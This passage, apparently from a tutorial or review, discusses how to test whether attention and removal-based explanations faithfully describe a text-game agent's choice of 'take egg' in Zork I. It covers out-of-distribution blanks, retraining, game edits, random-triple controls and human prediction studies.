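| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.187 | 0.097 | 0.330 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.212 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.213 | 0.052 | 0.081 |
| Logical inference (e-SNLI) | 0.105 | 0.081 | 0.437 | 0.583 | 0.487 |

Attention did clearly better than chance on film reviews and barely better on fact checking. On logical inference, the words with the most attention were worse at supporting the decision alone than random words were. Yet on five of the seven datasets, attention agreed with the evidence marked by people better than LIME or gradients did. A display can therefore look right to a reader and still do little better than chance in a removal test. (LIME has an advantage here because it is itself built from removals.)

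### When the measures disagree

In the invented results, the last action has higher comprehensiveness than the room description, 0.04 against 0.02, but the description has far better sufficiency, so the measures rank the two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this can happen with any two of three common measures: comprehensiveness, sufficiency, and a measure of how well importance scores predict changes in the output.

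They think "faithful" leaves open what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results, and they don't conclude that one measure is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also lists several definitions that are not equivalent, including one that requires the scores to add up to the total change in output. Scores based on single removals have trouble meeting this requirement when text is duplicated. In the table, the four separate drops add up to 0.10, while blanking just two of the texts together lowers the probability by 0.51.

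When explaining a text-game agent's choice, it helps to write down the claim before choosing the measure. Here, it is nearly true that the room description was enough for the agent to choose the egg, which is a claim about sufficiency, but false that the agent would not have chosen the egg without it, which is a claim about comprehensiveness. A reader can't tell from a bar of 0.90 which claim is meant.

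### The egg in the encoder and the egg in the mask

The graph needs two tests because it affects the command in two ways. *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (2020) introduced Q*BERT, which uses the same kind of mask as KG-A2C, so its graph needs both tests too.

To remove the egg from the encoder, the experimenter has to delete all of the egg's links, in the full graph and in every sub-graph. KG-A2C's rules can link an object both to "you" and to the current room, so deleting one link may leave another in place. If the experimenter only sets the egg's vector to zero, the node still passes messages between its neighbours. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) points out this problem and blocks the messages on the links instead. In KG-A2C, a node's starting vector also includes the relations on its incoming links, so the software has to recompute the neighbours'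 vectors after a deletion.

Removing the egg from the encoder, with the texts and the mask unchanged, lowers the probability of "take egg" from 0.62 to 0.55. The effect is small because the texts still mention the egg. If both texts are already blank, the same removal might lower the probability from 0.11 to 0.04. These results support the conclusion that the egg's place in the graph made the agent somewhat more likely to choose the command.

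Removing the egg from the mask lowers the probability to 0. The rule guarantees this for any object in any command, so the result shows only that the word had to be available. But if an experimenter deleted the egg from the stored graph and ran the usual software, both the encoder's input and the mask would change. The probability would fall from 0.62 to 0, and the experimenter might report that the agent relied entirely on its graph, although the encoder accounted for a drop of only 0.07.

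Widening the mask is more informative. If the experimenter allows all 697 words of *Zork I* and "take egg" falls to 0.45, the words that the mask had excluded would have taken 0.17 of the probability. (KG-A2C adds a few random words to its mask, so those have to stay the same in both passes.)

A reader with only the attention display would not have known that the highlighted description was replaceable, that the feedback, with its bar of 0.06, was an equally good substitute, that the graph contributed a little, or that the mask determined whether the command was possible at all.

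### The objection that blank text is unfamiliar

The main objection to removal tests is that the altered input is unlike anything in the model's training. Rooms in *Zork I* always have a description, so the agent never learned what to do without one. The probability may have fallen to 0.11 because the two blank texts were unfamiliar, not because the agent needed the information about the egg.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find the usual version of this objection too weak. For one trained model, they say, the cause of the drop is clear, because the experimenter removed something and the output changed. The problem is that people expect the result to reflect what the model learned from its data, but a model's response to a kind of input it never saw in training depends heavily on chance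 factors such as its random starting parameters.

Their example is a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, the experimenter replaces it with a blank marker. Each input is only one word long, so every test compares the classifier's output for the original word with its output for the marker alone, about which it learned nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg called this kind of problem a failure of aligned faithfulness, because the measurement is correct but people take it to mean something else.

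*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how far such behaviour can distort the scores. It adds a procedure that makes a classifier respond differently to cut-up texts. On a dataset of medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score on ordinary texts stayed at 58.2. Nobody would expect a game agent to have such a procedure, but the result shows that comprehensiveness can be high for reasons unconnected with the explanation.

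The method used to blank out words also affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and compared the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with a marker or hid them from the model's attention. Replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the marker.

Graphs have the same problem. *GInX-Eval* (2023) describes the risk as even greater for graphs, because a link is either present or absent, and *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of a two-link explanation taken from a much larger molecule. For a game agent, this is a bigger concern for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness. The agent sees many graphs with and without the egg during training, so deleting the egg produces a fairly ordinary graph, while a graph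 that contains only the egg is much more unusual.

### Real text instead of blanks

One reply is to replace the text with something realistic. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, had a second language model fill the gaps with fluent text. They counted an input as unfamiliar if the tested model found it less probable than 99 per cent of the original sentences. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which words to replace:

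| Replacement | Unfamiliar to a general chat model | Unfamiliar to the same base model after training on the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown-word marker | 97.3 to 99.8% | 0.6 to 1.8% |
| Mask marker | 93.3 to 98.5% | 0.0 to 0.5% |
| Deletion | 19.9 to 81.4% | 0.3 to 2.3% |
| Text from the best of the three generators | 1.4 to 1.7% | 0.7 to 1.3% |

Blanks were very unusual inputs for the general chat model and ordinary ones for the other model. The objection is therefore serious for some models and minor for others, and an experimenter can find out which by measuring how unusual blanks are for the model being tested. Language-model players that write their own commands are closer to the general chat model.

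A text game has already printed suitable replacement text, so nobody needs to generate it. In Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht's log, the tree's description after the agent takes the egg mentions the nest but no egg, and the feedback after "open nest" is "It is already open." Suppose putting in these two texts gives "take egg" a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the blanks. The drop is now 0.44 instead of 0.51. The agent depended on the text about the egg, but some of the original drop may have come from the blanks.

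Real text also has a drawback, because it adds new information. A description of the forest path would remove the mention of the egg but also make the agent more likely to choose "up". The experimenter should choose texts that change as little else as possible, try several, and report how much the results vary.

### Training the agent on blanks

The other reply is to train the model on texts with missing words, so that blanks are no longer unusual inputs. Hase and colleagues trained a model on two copies of each text, one complete and one with most of the words removed. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) used a similar method on 16 datasets with no loss of performance.

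The explanation scores changed a good deal. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues searched at random for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. The best comprehensiveness they found was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained on blanks. This supports the objection, because it suggests that much of the higher score came from how ordinary models react to missing words. (It isn't proof, since the two kinds of model may also differ in which words they use.)

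For a game agent, this reply has another drawback besides the million training steps. An agent that often loses its room description during training is likely to learn to use the feedback instead. The method would then increase the reliance on duplicates that the experimenter wanted to measure. The results would be valid for the new agent but not for the one in the published display.

In the remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) deletes the supposedly important inputs from the training data as well and trains five new models for each setting. If they do badly, the task needed those inputs. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that ROAR measures overall accuracy, not individual predictions, so it could not explain why the agent chose the egg. Duplicated inputs also hide the drop in accuracy until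 every copy is removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by ROAR scores alone, because the structure of the data affects the scores.

A researcher can also test the measure before using it. *F-Fidelity* (2024) spoils explanations with random changes of increasing size, so their correct order is known in advance, and checks whether its measure recovers that order. The same test on a ranking of texts or triples requires only more passes through the model. If the measure scores the spoiled rankings the same as the original, it is no use for judging the display.

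### Other games and other seeds

Editing the game avoids the problem of blanks, because the game then produces all the text. Atrey and colleagues used such edits on Atari agents. Here, the experimenter could remove the egg from the nest in the game's memory before the agent climbs the tree. This would also remove the word "egg" from the mask and force the probability to 0, so the experimenter has to put the word back by hand. Suppose the probability is then 0.16.

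A more interesting edit puts the egg on the forest path, where the agent has never seen it. If "take egg" has a probability of only 0.09 there, the agent's choice depends on both the text about the egg and something about the tree, such as the place name or the score at that point. Neither the bars in the display nor the removal tests, which were all run in the tree, would have suggested this.

All these results describe one trained agent. Xu et al. and Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht both averaged their scores over five runs, so a team that saved all its agents could repeat the less demanding checks on the other four without further training. Suppose that blanking both texts causes a drop of at least 0.4 in four of the five agents, but the description gets the most attention in two agents and the feedback in three. The researcher could then say that training in this game usually produces reliance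 on the text about the egg, and that which copy gets the weight depends largely on chance.

Training agents from other seeds also helps with the objection about unfamiliar input. If the agents respond similarly to real replacement text but very differently from one another to blanks, the results with blanks probably depend on the agents' starting parameters.

### Random triples as a control

Tests on people come last because they measure something different and there is little point recruiting participants for an explanation that has failed an earlier check. HEX-RL's study had no group that read random triples from the same graph, so a new study would need one. For the tree scene, for example, some participants would read "egg is interactable" and others might read "nest is interactable".

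*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) calls this kind of control critical and says that earlier studies lacked it, because any explanation might make people pay more attention to the task. Several experiments bear this out:

- In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), highlighting random words increased people's trust in a system that detected deception, although real highlights increased it more.
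- *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) gave some participants a written explanation that belonged to a different case. They judged the size of a model's error correctly 45.8 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for those with the right explanation and 45.0 per cent for those with none. The differences were not significant. Both kinds of explanation slightly raised average confidence.
- Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics with comments that were either useful ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn") or empty ("This move is the most advantageous"). Satisfaction did not differ significantly. In a later test without help, the group with useful comments scored 0.129 and the group with empty ones 0.102, a significant difference.

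The chess study is good evidence against relying on ratings, but only about 30 people in each group answered the survey, so it could have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction. Useful comments also did not lead to significantly better test results than no comments. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), random explanations reduced trust in a fairly accurate classifier, so people don't always accept nonsense.

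Even if people clearly preferred the triples selected by attention to random ones, this would show only that the explanation is plausible, meaning that attention selects facts that look relevant to people.

### Predicting the next command

A stricter test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the agent will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) distinguishes two versions. In forward prediction, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual prediction, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and then predict the output for a changed input. Participants first make predictions without explanations, so the result is a difference:

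gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without

Counterfactual prediction is a good check for the egg example. People see the scene, the command and the display, then predict what the agent would do if the room description were blank. "Take egg" stays at 0.60 in that case, but people who believe the bar of 0.90 will expect the agent to choose something else. The display would therefore make their predictions worse, and ratings of how convincing it looked could not reveal this. *Evaluating Explainable AI* found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped with counterfactual prediction.

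Studies of game agents give little evidence that heat maps alone help people understand an agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues gave 124 people saliency maps of a strategy-game agent, bars showing the rewards it expected, both, or neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), maps of important objects helped people predict what a Pac-Man agent would do no more than plain screenshots did. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people tried to work out an agent's goal. With a saliency method, they were right 22.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

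Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, trained a decision tree to imitate an agent and gave a language model the branch that led to each action. People predicted the agent's next actions more accurately with the resulting written explanations. But the method uses only the agent's observed behaviour, so better predictions are evidence that an explanation describes how the agent behaves, not how its network computed the command.

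Prediction tests need some adjustments for text games. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares a game with 4 possible actions, where guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, with one that has 144, where it would be right 0.7 per cent of the time. *Zork I* has far more possible commands, so participants should choose from Jericho's list of valid ones. The agent also samples its commands from a probability distribution. If "take egg" has a probability of 0.62, even someone who knew the policy perfectly would be right only 62 per cent of the time, so accuracy should be measured against that ceiling. The test must also include a group that sees no explanations. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports accuracies of 68.6, 75.0 and 77.6 per cent for three kinds of explanation, but all three groups received one,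 so the figures can't show how much any explanation helped compared with none.

Language models are a cheap substitute for human participants. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people and models, with and without explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a model standing in for a person can predict the answer without using the explanation. A model trained on a walkthrough of *Zork I* may predict "take egg" from memory, so it should also be tested with no explanation and with one from a different step. If its accuracy is the same in all three conditions, the test has measured what the model learned about the game in training.
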